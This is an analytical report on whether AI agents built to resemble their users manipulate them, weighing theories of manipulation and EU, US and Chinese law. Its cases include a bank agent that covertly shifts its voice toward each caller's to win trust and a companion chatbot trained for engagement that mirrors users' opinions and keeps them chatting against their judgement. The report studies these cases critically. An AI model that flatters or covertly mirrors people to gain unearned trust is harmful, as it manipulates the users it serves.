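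Whether the clinic's influence is legitimate depends on what it hopes patients will come to think. If a patient fears that a counsellor of another race will look down on her, and the fear is misplaced because the counsellor is software, easing it brings her emotions closer to what the situation warrants. But if the clinic hopes she will assume the counsellor has lived through racism, it is trying to give her a false belief.

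The companion chatbot has no intentions of the kind Noggle had in mind in 1996, and its makers never aimed to make it resemble its users. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2025 version of the theory defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. Someone who means to stop chatting at eleven and is still chatting at two makes this kind of mistake. Critics doubt that the badness of a mistake explains why people who discover they were manipulated feel violated rather than merely mistaken.

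### Bypassing reflection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective choice. He objects that such influence disrespects people's autonomy and dignity, and that their choices may serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own.

The bank fails Sunstein's test because the timbre of the agent's voice, unlike an interest rate, gives the caller nothing to think about. The runner's coach probably passes because she thought about it before she built it, even though she doesn't reconsider every morning. The clinic engages its patients' judgement more by offering a choice of faces than it would by assigning one, but a page of photographs without explanation doesn't engage it much. The companion can also count as manipulative, because Sunstein's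 definition doesn't require a plan.

The difficulty is that people do many things without reflecting, often for good reasons. Barnhill (2016) challenged the definition in a commentary on Sunstein's article, and Klenk agrees with her that an influence can fail to engage reflection without being manipulative. A clear, friendly voice on the bank's phone line would be an example. The definition relies on the word "sufficiently" to distinguish that voice from one that copies the caller, but it doesn't say how much reflection is sufficient. Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. According to the summary in The Living Library's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the objections grow stronger as the manipulator's motives become more selfish and as attempts to bypass people's judgement become more successful.

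*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) makes a similar distinction for AI. Rationally persuasive systems rely on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulative systems exploit cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information.

Judging influence by its mechanism makes it clearer that a single conversation can contain both rational persuasion and manipulation. The bank's agent may quote an accurate interest rate in a voice that exploits the caller's preference for her own. This test also counts a chatbot that floods people with plausible but inaccurate claims as manipulative, even though it appears to be using rational persuasion. But if mechanism is the only criterion, the runner's coach may be manipulative as well, because fondness for one's own face is presumably a bias even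 when the runner uses it deliberately. The clinic's avatars may similarly rely on people's quick assumption that someone who looks like them will understand them.

### Not caring about reasons

Klenk's own proposal concerns how an influencer chooses a method. A person manipulates someone when both of these are true:

1. The person uses some method to get the other to do, think or feel something.
2. The person disregards whether the method reveals to the other any reasons there may be for doing so.

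Klenk first called manipulative influence "careless", but the word suggested laziness, and manipulators often take great care. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls it "indifferent" instead, and considers the function of the influence rather than the influencer's aim. A system can have the function of keeping people engaged even if nobody intended its particular effects. His example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which picks videos because they will hold a viewer's attention, whether or not they give the viewer any reason to watch. A companion chatbot is the same kind of system, so Klenk's theory covers it without requiring proof that its designers meant to manipulate users.

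The bank is manipulative on this theory too, even if it announces what it is doing, because it still picked the voice for its effect. Whether the clinic is manipulative depends on its reasons. It might offer the avatars because patients who feel at ease are better able to weigh advice, or only because fewer of them drop out. The runner using the coach isn't influencing another person, but the company that sells the app might be. If it offers users their own faces because this reduces cancellations, it is indifferent in Klenk's sense. But an own-face avatar can also reveal a reason. An aged version of a runner's face, for example, might remind her that she will still need her knees in thirty years.

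The theory counts a wide range of conduct as manipulative. A bank that chose one voice for all its customers because they liked it best in a trial would be just as indifferent to their reasons. So would a politician who offers voters sound arguments only because they win votes, an example Klenk takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Klenk admits that the theory risks classing far too much generative AI as manipulative. But he treats manipulation as morally neutral in itself, and thinks that parents may often manipulate young children without doing wrong. Calling a design manipulative in his sense therefore does not settle whether it is objectionable.

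| Is it manipulation? | Own-face coach | Clinic's avatars | Bank's drifting voice | Engagement-trained companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No, if patients are right about the purpose | Yes | No, because nobody intended it |
| Leading astray (Noggle, 1996) | No | Only if the clinic wants a false belief | Yes, unless the designers think more trust is warranted | No, because nobody intended it |
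| Bypassing reflection (Sunstein) | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Exploiting biases (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Possibly, on the seller's part | Depends on why the clinic offers them | Yes | Yes |

The bank's case counts as manipulation on every theory, apart from the loophole for sincere designers. The theories disagree about the companion, mainly over whether there can be manipulation without a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes some compromises, such as saying that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or blaming designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. Blaming the designers seems more useful here, because a company that rewards a chatbot only for engagement can foresee roughly how it will behave.

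### What the user knows and chooses

The theories differ mainly over which fact is decisive, but what the user knows matters in nearly all of them. The trust game with cloned voices suggested that it isn't enough for the caller to know she is talking to software. She would need to know that the voice has become more like hers, and that the bank hopes she will trust it more as a result.

Letting a user choose an AI that resembles her helps make the resemblance legitimate only if she knows about it. Suppose an operator generates five voices from a recording of a user's voice and invites her to pick her favourite. She chooses without knowing that every option resembles her. Telling users about the resemblance without giving them a choice isn't much better, as when a bank offers no other voice and no human to speak to. A choice also covers only what the user had in mind when she made it. A patient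 who picks a Black AI counsellor has agreed to a face and a name, but not to hearing about the counsellor's childhood in Atlanta.

### Interests, evidence and false impressions

The coach helps the runner reach her own goal, while the bank uses its voice for its own benefit. That difference explains much of our reaction, but good intentions don't settle whether influence is legitimate. Suppose the bank used its drifting voice only to keep panicking customers on the line long enough to stop them sending money to a fraudster. That would be far better than using it to sell loans, and possibly justified. The bank would still have a reason to prefer an equally effective open method, such as a calm voice that was the same for everyone. Many philosophers think that manipulation always, or at least usually, counts against an action, but that a strong enough reason can outweigh it.

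A matched feature is more troubling when people take it as evidence of something unrelated to it. If a bank's AI agent matches its voice to every caller, whatever it is selling, a caller can't infer from the voice whether a loan suits her, much as she can infer almost nothing from a sycophantic chatbot's agreement about whether she is right. Any trust in the loan that she gains from the voice is misplaced, even if the loan happens to be good. A human adviser's local accent could be weak evidence that he knows which local lenders to avoid, but an agent's imitated accent is not evidence of such knowledge.

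Irrelevant features are common, and liking an agent's voice is as harmless in itself as liking the typeface on a bank's website. The problem begins when an operator relies on that liking to produce trust, or a purchase, that the agent hasn't earned.

Some matches also imply something false. The bank's agent doesn't have to say anything about itself, but an avatar's race suggests life experience it doesn't have, and a matched character that says it has had the user's worry claims such experience outright. In Noggle's theory, deliberately creating a false impression is manipulation even if nothing stated is false. A chatbot that tells users it isn't real, like the one in the racial-matching study, removes the worst of the false impression while keeping the face the patient asked for.

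How much this matters depends on how vulnerable the user is. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* uses the example of a mental-health assistant that appeals to social stereotypes to show how hard it is to classify influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion. Patients in distress may be less able to question such an appeal, and bad guidance can harm them more. The finding that lookalike avatars worked better on people with low self-esteem is consistent with this. But a patient who has learned to distrust doctors may also gain the most from a counsellor she feels able to talk to, so her vulnerability is a reason for the clinic to match her carefully, not to avoid matching altogether.

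### Would the effect survive disclosure?

One appealing test is whether the resemblance would still work if the user were told about it and its purpose. The philosopher Alan Strudler described manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware" of it. If the bank told callers, "We have adjusted this voice to sound like yours so that you will trust us," some would presumably hang up. The runner, by contrast, already knows about her coach's face, and the resemblance still works.

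The test is useful, but it can miss manipulation and can also rule out influence that nobody objects to. An influence can survive disclosure and still be manipulative, as with Klenk's marketing expert, who knew all about the advertisements and was affected anyway. Disclosure can also weaken a harmless influence. For example, a host who explains that he dimmed the lights to make his guests talk more freely will probably get less conversation, though he wronged no one by dimming them.

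A better test may be whether the user would accept this influence if she knew about it. The guests would probably laugh, and the runner has already accepted her coach. Some callers might not mind the bank's voice either, particularly if they found it easier to understand, but the bank can't assume that of everyone, and it has avoided asking. For the companion chatbot, the answer might depend on what it has learned, since a user could be happy that it has picked up her slang but dismayed that it has also picked up her politics.

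### People do this to each other

Salespeople copy their customers, therapists adjust to their clients, and friends pick up each other's phrases. If that is acceptable, it may seem unfair to condemn a machine for doing the same.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is common, often benign or even valuable, as in the early stages of a romance, and that it leaves people free to make their own choices. Shlomo Cohen similarly regards it as a social lubricant that gets people past awkwardness and insecurity. On their view, the bank's influence is illegitimate only if it did something worse than make a conversation go smoothly.

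But most human mirroring is unintentional, and friends who start to sound alike usually have no commercial motive. The closest human equivalent to the bank is a salesman who has trained himself to copy customers because it raises his commission. Many people would object to him too if they knew, so the comparison may be a reason to criticize the salesman rather than to excuse the bank.

The relationship between the people involved also matters. Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of that relationship. A therapist who slows her speech for an anxious client is doing what the client came for, and her professional duties limit how she may use the client's trust. Someone who calls a bank to ask about loans wants information. Noggle thinks friendship involves an implicit agreement not to manipulate each other. A company that presents its chatbot as a friend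 invites users to rely on that agreement, while training the chatbot toward a goal that doesn't include keeping it.

An AI agent can also copy more of a customer than a salesman can. A salesman can lean forward when his customer does and repeat her favourite phrase, but he can't take on the timbre of her voice. He has only one face and one past, while an AI agent can present different ones to each customer.

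### Every agent has to sound like something

A bank's voice agent needs a voice, and any voice will resemble some callers more than others. Defenders of nudges, small changes in presentation that make people more likely to choose a particular option, have used a similar argument. They argue that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so the manager may as well put fruit there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a crowded subway car in which passengers can't help bumping into each other. A man on his way to a job interview deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the train just as the doors close. His action isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, some callers to a bank would always have heard a voice a little like their own, but that doesn't mean the bank may match its voice to every caller's in order to sell loans.

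The bank also doesn't need a voice that changes with the caller. It could use a single voice that most people find easy to understand, or let callers pick.

Using a single voice, however, favors customers who share its accent, because they hear a familiar accent on every call and other customers don't. That is a fair reason to offer several voices, but not to change them secretly.

### People who are poorly served

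The practical case for matching is strongest for people whom existing services fail. Non-white therapists are scarce in the United States, and most Black participants in the racial-matching study preferred a counsellor of their own race when they could choose. Forbidding race-matched avatars because race is irrelevant to software would mainly deprive patients who want them, leaving those patients with a default avatar that other people find comfortable.

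The clinic in the example meets that need openly. Another clinic might guess each patient's race from her name and photograph instead of offering her a choice, then assign a matching avatar because it expects the match to keep her in treatment longer. That clinic means well, and its prediction may be right. But it could have got most of the same benefit by asking her, so it can't claim that secrecy was necessary.

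A company that makes its system resemble a user may also have guessed wrong about what that user wants. In later work, Sunstein gives a reason to object to manipulation that doesn't depend on autonomy. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so replacing their choices with an outsider's tends to make them worse off. A dialect experiment by Basoah and colleagues shows how an outsider can guess wrong. They predicted that people would trust an agent more, and rely on it more, if it used their own dialect or slang, but the opposite was true for speakers of African American English. A company that expected the same and didn't test it might have switched all of these users to the dialect and described the change as inclusive.

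### If the effects are small

The experiments on self-morphs found little or no effect, and copying a user's movements hardly helps. If covert matching doesn't change what people do, perhaps nobody needs to worry about it.

Trying to influence someone covertly can be wrong even if it fails. Noggle models manipulation on lying, and a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it. A bank that uses voice-matching software to try to win undeserved trust treats its callers badly whether or not the software works. El-Sayed and colleagues likewise separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome, and argue that existing safeguards focus too much on outcomes.

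On the hidden-influence view, however, a failed attempt isn't strictly manipulation, although a practice can still be manipulative if a reasonable person would expect it to succeed. Evidence about whether resemblance works therefore helps determine whether using it is wrong, as well as whether it does harm. A designer who has read the null results on faces and still blends in a trace of the user's own face, without expecting it to work, is hardly attempting to influence the user. Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is never wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right. If so, the bank's callers might have to base their complaint on the voiceprint it computed from their speech without permission, rather than on the loan.

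In the opposite case, the matching works but does no damage. The bank's voice might persuade a caller to take a loan that turns out to be the best available, so she loses nothing. If she later learns how the bank persuaded her, she may still feel that it made a fool of her, and the theories based on autonomy can explain why she would be right. This is harder to explain in terms of welfare alone, because the only basis would be the risk the bank took with her money. She does seem to have been wronged, but the wrong is fairly small, and it would be strange to treat it as seriously as ruining her.

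For harm, scale matters more than the size of the effect on any one person. Suppose the bank takes 10 million calls a year, and a matched voice raises the share of callers who accept a loan from 10% to 10.5%. Suppose also that each additional loan costs the borrower $200 more than it is worth to her. Then

10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000 additional loans

50,000 × $200 = $10 million

The average loss is one dollar a call, and hardly anyone will complain because nobody can tell which 50,000 borrowers would otherwise have declined. A test would need about 58,000 callers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. That is far more than a psychology laboratory could recruit, but fewer than the bank handles in a week.

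Despite their null results, Peer and colleagues wanted policymakers and the public to know about the technique, and asked whether companies with more resources and stronger incentives might find a version that worked. The average effect could be near zero even if the technique had a larger effect on a few users, and a company could use a system that learns from each user's responses to find those users and concentrate on them.

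But if the true effect is zero, 10 million calls produce no harm, and we can't assume an effect just because a company would have a motive to find one. The argument from scale is more convincing for voices than for faces, because people entrusted money to a cloned voice more often than to the default one. It also applies to benefits. A familiar voice that helped one patient in 200 stay in treatment would help many people if every clinic used it.

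Small effects are a better argument for making resemblance a low priority for regulators. A regulator with a limited budget would probably prevent more harm by pursuing agents that make false claims about a loan than by measuring how closely their voices match their customers'. But small effects don't excuse the bank. If its own test shows that matching does nothing, the bank has no reason to keep the feature, and if the test shows that matching increases sales, the bank can't also claim that the effect is too small to matter.

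## Which laws and company rules already apply?

The bank agent that gradually shifts its voice toward each caller's is a useful test of existing rules because it avoids most of what they prohibit. Suppose the agent says at the start of every call that it is an AI, describes the bank's loans accurately, and impersonates nobody. The bank conceals only that it uses the caller's voiceprint to make the agent sound more like her.

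None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China directly addresses AI systems designed to resemble their users. Several could still apply through their rules on manipulation, biometric data or disclosure. The outcome often depends on details that have little to do with manipulation, such as whether the seller is a bank or a phone company.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

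The obvious place to start is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Act's bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. The bank breaks this one only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its AI system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
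2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made.
3. This "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group.

The European Commission published draft guidance on the bans in February 2025. DLA Piper (2025) described the draft as neither binding nor authoritative. The Commission's later text, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), dates from July 2025 and doesn't bind courts either.

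The bank probably meets the first condition, because it picks the agent's voice for an effect that it hopes callers won't notice. That fits "purposefully manipulative" well. The change in voice isn't subliminal in the usual sense, because callers can hear the voice, and the Act's preamble uses "subliminal" for sounds and images that people can't perceive. The companion chatbot that came to resemble its users without anyone planning it could also meet the condition, because the guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques during training.

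The second condition is harder to prove. Suppose again that the matched voice raises the share of callers who accept a loan from 10% to 10.5%. The share of borrowers who wouldn't otherwise have borrowed is then

0.5 / 10.5 ≈ 4.8%

or about one in 21. The bank's own test could establish that figure, but nobody could tell which borrowers it describes. A regulator might get round this because the ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group. Even so, the Act takes its wording almost unchanged from EU consumer law, where the benchmark is usually the average consumer, and the average caller makes the same decision with either voice.

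The case would most likely fail on the requirement of significant harm. The harm can be financial and doesn't have to be intended, but in the earlier example the borrower lost only $200 on each additional loan. Significant harm is still arguable, because the losses totaled $10 million and the guidelines count the scale of harm among the relevant factors. The bank would reply that, under the preamble, "common and legitimate commercial practices" that comply with other laws aren't in themselves harmful manipulation.

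The ban would therefore be more likely to apply to a lender that used matched voices to sell ruinous loans than to one that sold ordinary loans. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It might apply if the bank matched its voice only for callers in debt, but it also requires significant harm. It doesn't list low self-esteem, which seemed to make people easier for lookalike avatars to persuade.

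Matching by race can break a simpler rule, Article 5(1)(g), which bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions or certain other sensitive traits. A clinic that used software to infer each patient's race from her photograph and assign a counsellor of the same race would probably fall under this ban, and a regulator wouldn't have to show that anyone was harmed. The ban wouldn't apply if the software used only her name, because a name isn't biometric data.

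### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers to design their systems so that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious. The bank's announcement satisfies that duty and, judging by the trust game with cloned voices, may not reduce trust.

The Act also requires labels on deepfakes, but its definition suits a fake recording of a politician much better than it suits the agent's voice. A deepfake must resemble an existing person, place or event, and it must be something that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The agent's voice does resemble an existing person, the caller. But she is the only listener, and she knows that she isn't the one speaking, so nothing false appears authentic to her.

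If the agent also inferred callers' moods from their voices, the bank would have to tell them it was using an emotion-recognition system. The bank has no such duty when measuring how similar two voices are.

### Is a voiceprint biometric data if nobody uses it for identification?

Article 4(14) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data as data that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person and result from technical processing of their physical or behavioural characteristics. A voiceprint meets this definition because the network that computes it was trained to tell speakers apart. Article 9 forbids processing sensitive data without explicit consent or another specific justification, but it covers biometric data only when the processing is "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person".

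The bank's voiceprint is biometric data, but on the natural reading it doesn't get Article 9's stronger protection, because the bank isn't trying to identify the caller. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy regulators, makes the same distinction in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants. Many banks also use voiceprints to verify callers, and Article 9 does cover that use. A customer who agreed to a voiceprint for security hasn't agreed to its use in sales, and the GDPR restricts reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one.

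Matching a user's opinions or ethnicity can fall under stricter rules than matching a voice. Political opinions and ethnic origin are sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR, however a company uses them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the article also covers data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. A company whose agent stored a caller's views on immigration to agree with her would usually need her explicit consent.

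Ordinary data protection rules still apply to the voiceprint, and they may be the bank's biggest problem in Europe. The bank must tell callers its purpose when it collects their data, and it needs a legal basis for using the data. If it relies on its legitimate interest in selling loans, it must weigh that interest against callers' rights and reasonable expectations, and few callers expect a bank to analyse their voices so that its agent can sound like them. Callers also have an absolute right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing.

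These duties come close to requiring disclosure of the match. But a company may describe the purpose as something like "personalising your experience" in a privacy notice that most callers will never read. A regulator could reject that wording as too vague, but would first have to discover what the software does.

### European consumer law, now and as proposed

Consumer law applies whatever type of data is used. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, in force since 2005, prohibits misleading and aggressive selling and, more generally, practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort consumers' decisions. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes falsely presenting oneself as a consumer. An agent that told a caller it had once taken out the same loan would presumably break that rule, even if it quoted the interest rate accurately. Matching the caller's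 voice involves no such false statement, so a regulator would have to rely on the general test and would face the same difficulty about the average consumer.

Since June 2026, EU countries have had to prevent traders who sell financial services at a distance from designing online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. "Online interface" covers software in general, so it probably includes an agent in a banking app, but it is less certain that it includes an ordinary phone call. This rule is more promising than the AI Act's ban because it doesn't require proof of significant harm.

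The Digital Services Act has a similar prohibition, but only for online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which host and publish other people's content. It doesn't cover a bank's own sales line. Platforms also may not show advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, including ethnicity. A social network that classified its users by race and showed them advertisements with faces of the same race would break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a system that has no category for race but learns from clicks which users respond to which faces, as Facebook's delivery system seems to have done in the United States.

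On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes its main provisions. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It would extend the Digital Services Act's test beyond platforms and absorb the separate rule on financial services. Article 12 would similarly extend the limits on advertisements that use sensitive data. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements widespread across the Union.

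The proposal would also treat certain designs as unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts ten of these among 62 banned practices, including false impressions of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The Commission could add to the ten by delegated act, without new legislation, so it could add covertly matched voices if it found evidence that they did harm. A trader might argue, though, that Parliament and the Council must decide on so broad an extension.

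The proposal's rules on AI agents won't help the caller, because they cover agents that make contracts on the consumer's behalf, and the bank's agent works for the seller. Under those rules, a shopper would choose, for example, whether her agent must ask before each purchase. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved. Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the regulation would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

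The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, comes closer to regulating rapport with children. It would require providers of companions open to minors, and of general chatbots, to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). A companion that adopted a teenager's slang, opinions and sense of humour could fall under this rule. Roeingh points out that providers would find it hard to test for a harm that may take months to emerge.

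### American consumer protection

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision. If a survey showed that many callers would hang up on learning that the AI was designed to resemble them, the FTC could argue that not telling them was a material omission.

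Unfairness may be easier to prove. The statute requires "substantial injury" that is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves" and not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Callers can't avoid an influence they have no way of detecting. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so 50,000 borrowers losing $200 each would probably be enough. The case under the AI Act would be much weaker on the same figures.

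But the FTC has no authority over banks. Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau similar powers over them, plus the power to act against "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect her own interests when choosing a financial product. The drifting voice fits that description well, but the Bureau dropped many of its enforcement cases in 2025. The insurer in the first example would answer mainly to state insurance regulators. Of the possible sellers, a phone company would face the greatest risk of FTC action.

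Invented life stories are easier to challenge than matched voices because they make claims that can be false. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned testimonials from people who don't exist. An advertisement in which a matched character says a course rescued her career would break that rule. The rule doesn't cover a character who tells the same story in a chat without recommending anything for sale.

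A lender that matched its agent's apparent race to the caller's would also face problems under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids racial discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. The lender could argue that it treats all callers the same because each gets an agent who resembles them, but it would still have recorded or guessed each applicant's race, which credit law generally discourages.

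### Illinois and the voiceprint

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 deals with voiceprints more directly than the GDPR. The act defines biometric identifiers to include a "voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing, state the specific purpose and how long it will keep the data, and obtain a written release. These duties aren't limited to companies that want to identify people. A company that collected voiceprints to make its agent more persuasive would have to state that purpose in writing.

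Courts have disagreed about whether the data must be able to identify someone. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta because its numerical "face signatures" couldn't identify anyone. A company that maps users' faces to make self-morphs might use the same defence. That defence would be less convincing for a voiceprint, which distinguishes speakers. In 2022 a federal judge let a customer's lawsuit against McDonald's proceed based on his allegation that its automated drive-through software extracted a voiceprint from his order.

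People can sue without proving any loss, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. An app that scanned the faces of 100,000 people in Illinois without a release, to give each of them a lookalike coach, could owe

100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million

The bank would owe nothing, because the Act exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy law. Texas has a similar biometric law that exempts voiceprints that financial institutions retain. These exemptions would cover the insurer too, though perhaps not an outside software firm that computed the voiceprints for it.

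People might also be able to sue under laws on likeness. California lets anyone, not just celebrities, sue a company that knowingly uses their voice to sell something without their consent. But in 1988, a federal appeals court held that this statute covered only a person's actual voice, in a case about a Ford commercial in which a singer imitated Bette Midler. Midler won on a different ground, because her voice was widely known. A synthetic voice made to sound partly like the caller's doesn't fit either rule well, and no court seems to have considered a case where the only person who hears the voice is the person it resembles.

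### Companion and advertising laws in California and New York

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can keep up a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly tell users that it isn't. Operators must also have a procedure for handling talk of suicide and give users they know are minors further protections, such as reminders to take a break.

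New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to "simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't communicating with a human.

Both laws exclude customer-service bots, so neither applies to the bank. They do apply to the companion that grew to resemble its users, but it could remind people every three hours that it was an AI and keep repeating their opinions back to them between reminders. Neither law limits how closely a companion may resemble its user or requires the operator to mention the resemblance.

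Since June 2026, New York has also required advertisers to disclose a computer-generated performer that looks human but isn't recognisable as any real performer. A video advertisement would need a disclosure label whether its invented presenter shared some of the viewer's features or was the same for everybody, so viewers couldn't tell from the label which kind they were watching. The law exempts audio advertisements, so a matched voice on the radio or in a podcast needs no label.

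### China's rules on humanlike AI

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional influence by AI. Five government bodies issued interim measures on humanlike interactive services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). They cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction.

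Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures do not cover customer service without such interaction. That excludes the bank's current agent. If the bank turned it into a financial "friend" that chatted with customers every week, the measures would probably apply, and Article 31 would also require it to follow the financial regulators' rules.

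Two prohibitions in Article 8 are relevant to the companion. The first covers "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction" (Latham & Watkins' translation) where this damages users' real relationships. This is the closest any of these laws comes to banning sycophancy. The second covers manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate rights and interests. Latham & Watkins translate the method as "emotional manipulation", while City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, uses a phrase meaning psychological manipulation. The Japanese wording is broader and fits a matched voice better, since users can come to trust a voice without feeling much emotion.

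Both prohibitions depend on harm, but Article 10 doesn't. It forbids providers from running a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. A company that trained its companion solely to keep people talking would have trouble showing that dependence wasn't a goal.

Providers must also submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The required topics include training data, how long people use the service, and protections for minors and the elderly. The list doesn't mention how the service adapts its character to each user, although that could come under a final item for other important matters. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, and it applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or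 health. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a more serious threat.

A second set of Chinese rules may eventually cover matched faces. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) describes draft measures on digital humans, which are virtual figures that simulate human appearance. According to MLex's *China proposes rules for digital virtual-human services* (2026), providers would have to protect people's personality rights when using their sensitive data to model such a figure. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* lists the draft as still under review after consultation closed on 6 May.

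China's Civil Code protects a person's voice much as it protects her portrait, which others generally can't reproduce without consent. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied this to an AI-generated voice because listeners could recognise the speaker. Under that reasoning, a bank that cloned a caller's voice would be at risk, but one that used a moderately similar voice might not be.

### What the companies require

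AI companies' own rules address some of what the laws miss, particularly assistants agreeing with their users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, includes a rule against sycophancy, which states that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". Under the same rule, the facts in an answer shouldn't change with how the user phrases the question. The Model Spec also prohibits using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. It allows the assistant to take on different accents if it avoids stereotypes.

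Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, sets a stricter standard for influence. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and relevant emotional appeals, but not with techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". Claude should treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something is wrong. A business can give Claude another name and personality, but can't have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

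The bank's drifting voice appears to violate the constitution's standard. But the standard governs what the model writes, and in many voice agents separate software turns that text into speech. The model could answer honestly throughout the call without any information about how it sounds. The bank could use a language model that meets the standard and still add voice matching in the speech software.

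Voice companies control that second step. ElevenLabs, one of the largest, prohibits cloning someone's voice without their consent or a legal right to do so, and makes customers who want its highest-quality clones verify that the voice is their own. For its custom voice service, Microsoft requires a recording in which the speaker acknowledges that the customer will create a synthetic version of their voice. The companies wrote these rules with actors and victims of fraud in mind, but the rules also protect the bank's caller, because the bank wants to copy her voice.

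A bank can avoid the consent rule fairly easily. It could adjust a stock voice to sound more like the caller without cloning the caller's voice. It could also run open-source software on its own computers, where no voice company can see what it does.

### Resembling the listener

Most of these rules address deception, either by pretending to be somebody else, such as a relative in distress, a celebrity or a satisfied customer, or by hiding that the speaker is an AI. The bank's agent does neither, and no rule specifically requires a company to tell people that it has made an AI resemble them, or to ask them first. Privacy law comes closest for faces and voices, but it regulates how a company collects the data more than how it uses the resemblance.

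New York has adopted a comparable rule for prices. Since November 2025, many businesses that set a price using a customer's personal data must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Under this rule, a company that tailors both the price of a hotel room and the voice of the AI system selling it may have to disclose only the tailored price.

The table assumes that a company tells users its agent is an AI but doesn't tell them it is made to resemble them. "Identity" means a race, background or life story that the agent claims to have.

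| Rule | Face | Voice | Opinions | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | If significant harm is likely | If significant harm is likely | If significant harm is likely | If significant harm is likely |
| EU AI Act, biometric sorting ban | No | No | Only if inferred from biometrics | If race is inferred from biometrics |
| GDPR | Purpose and legal basis needed | Purpose and legal basis needed | Explicit consent usually needed for politics | Explicit consent usually needed for ethnicity |
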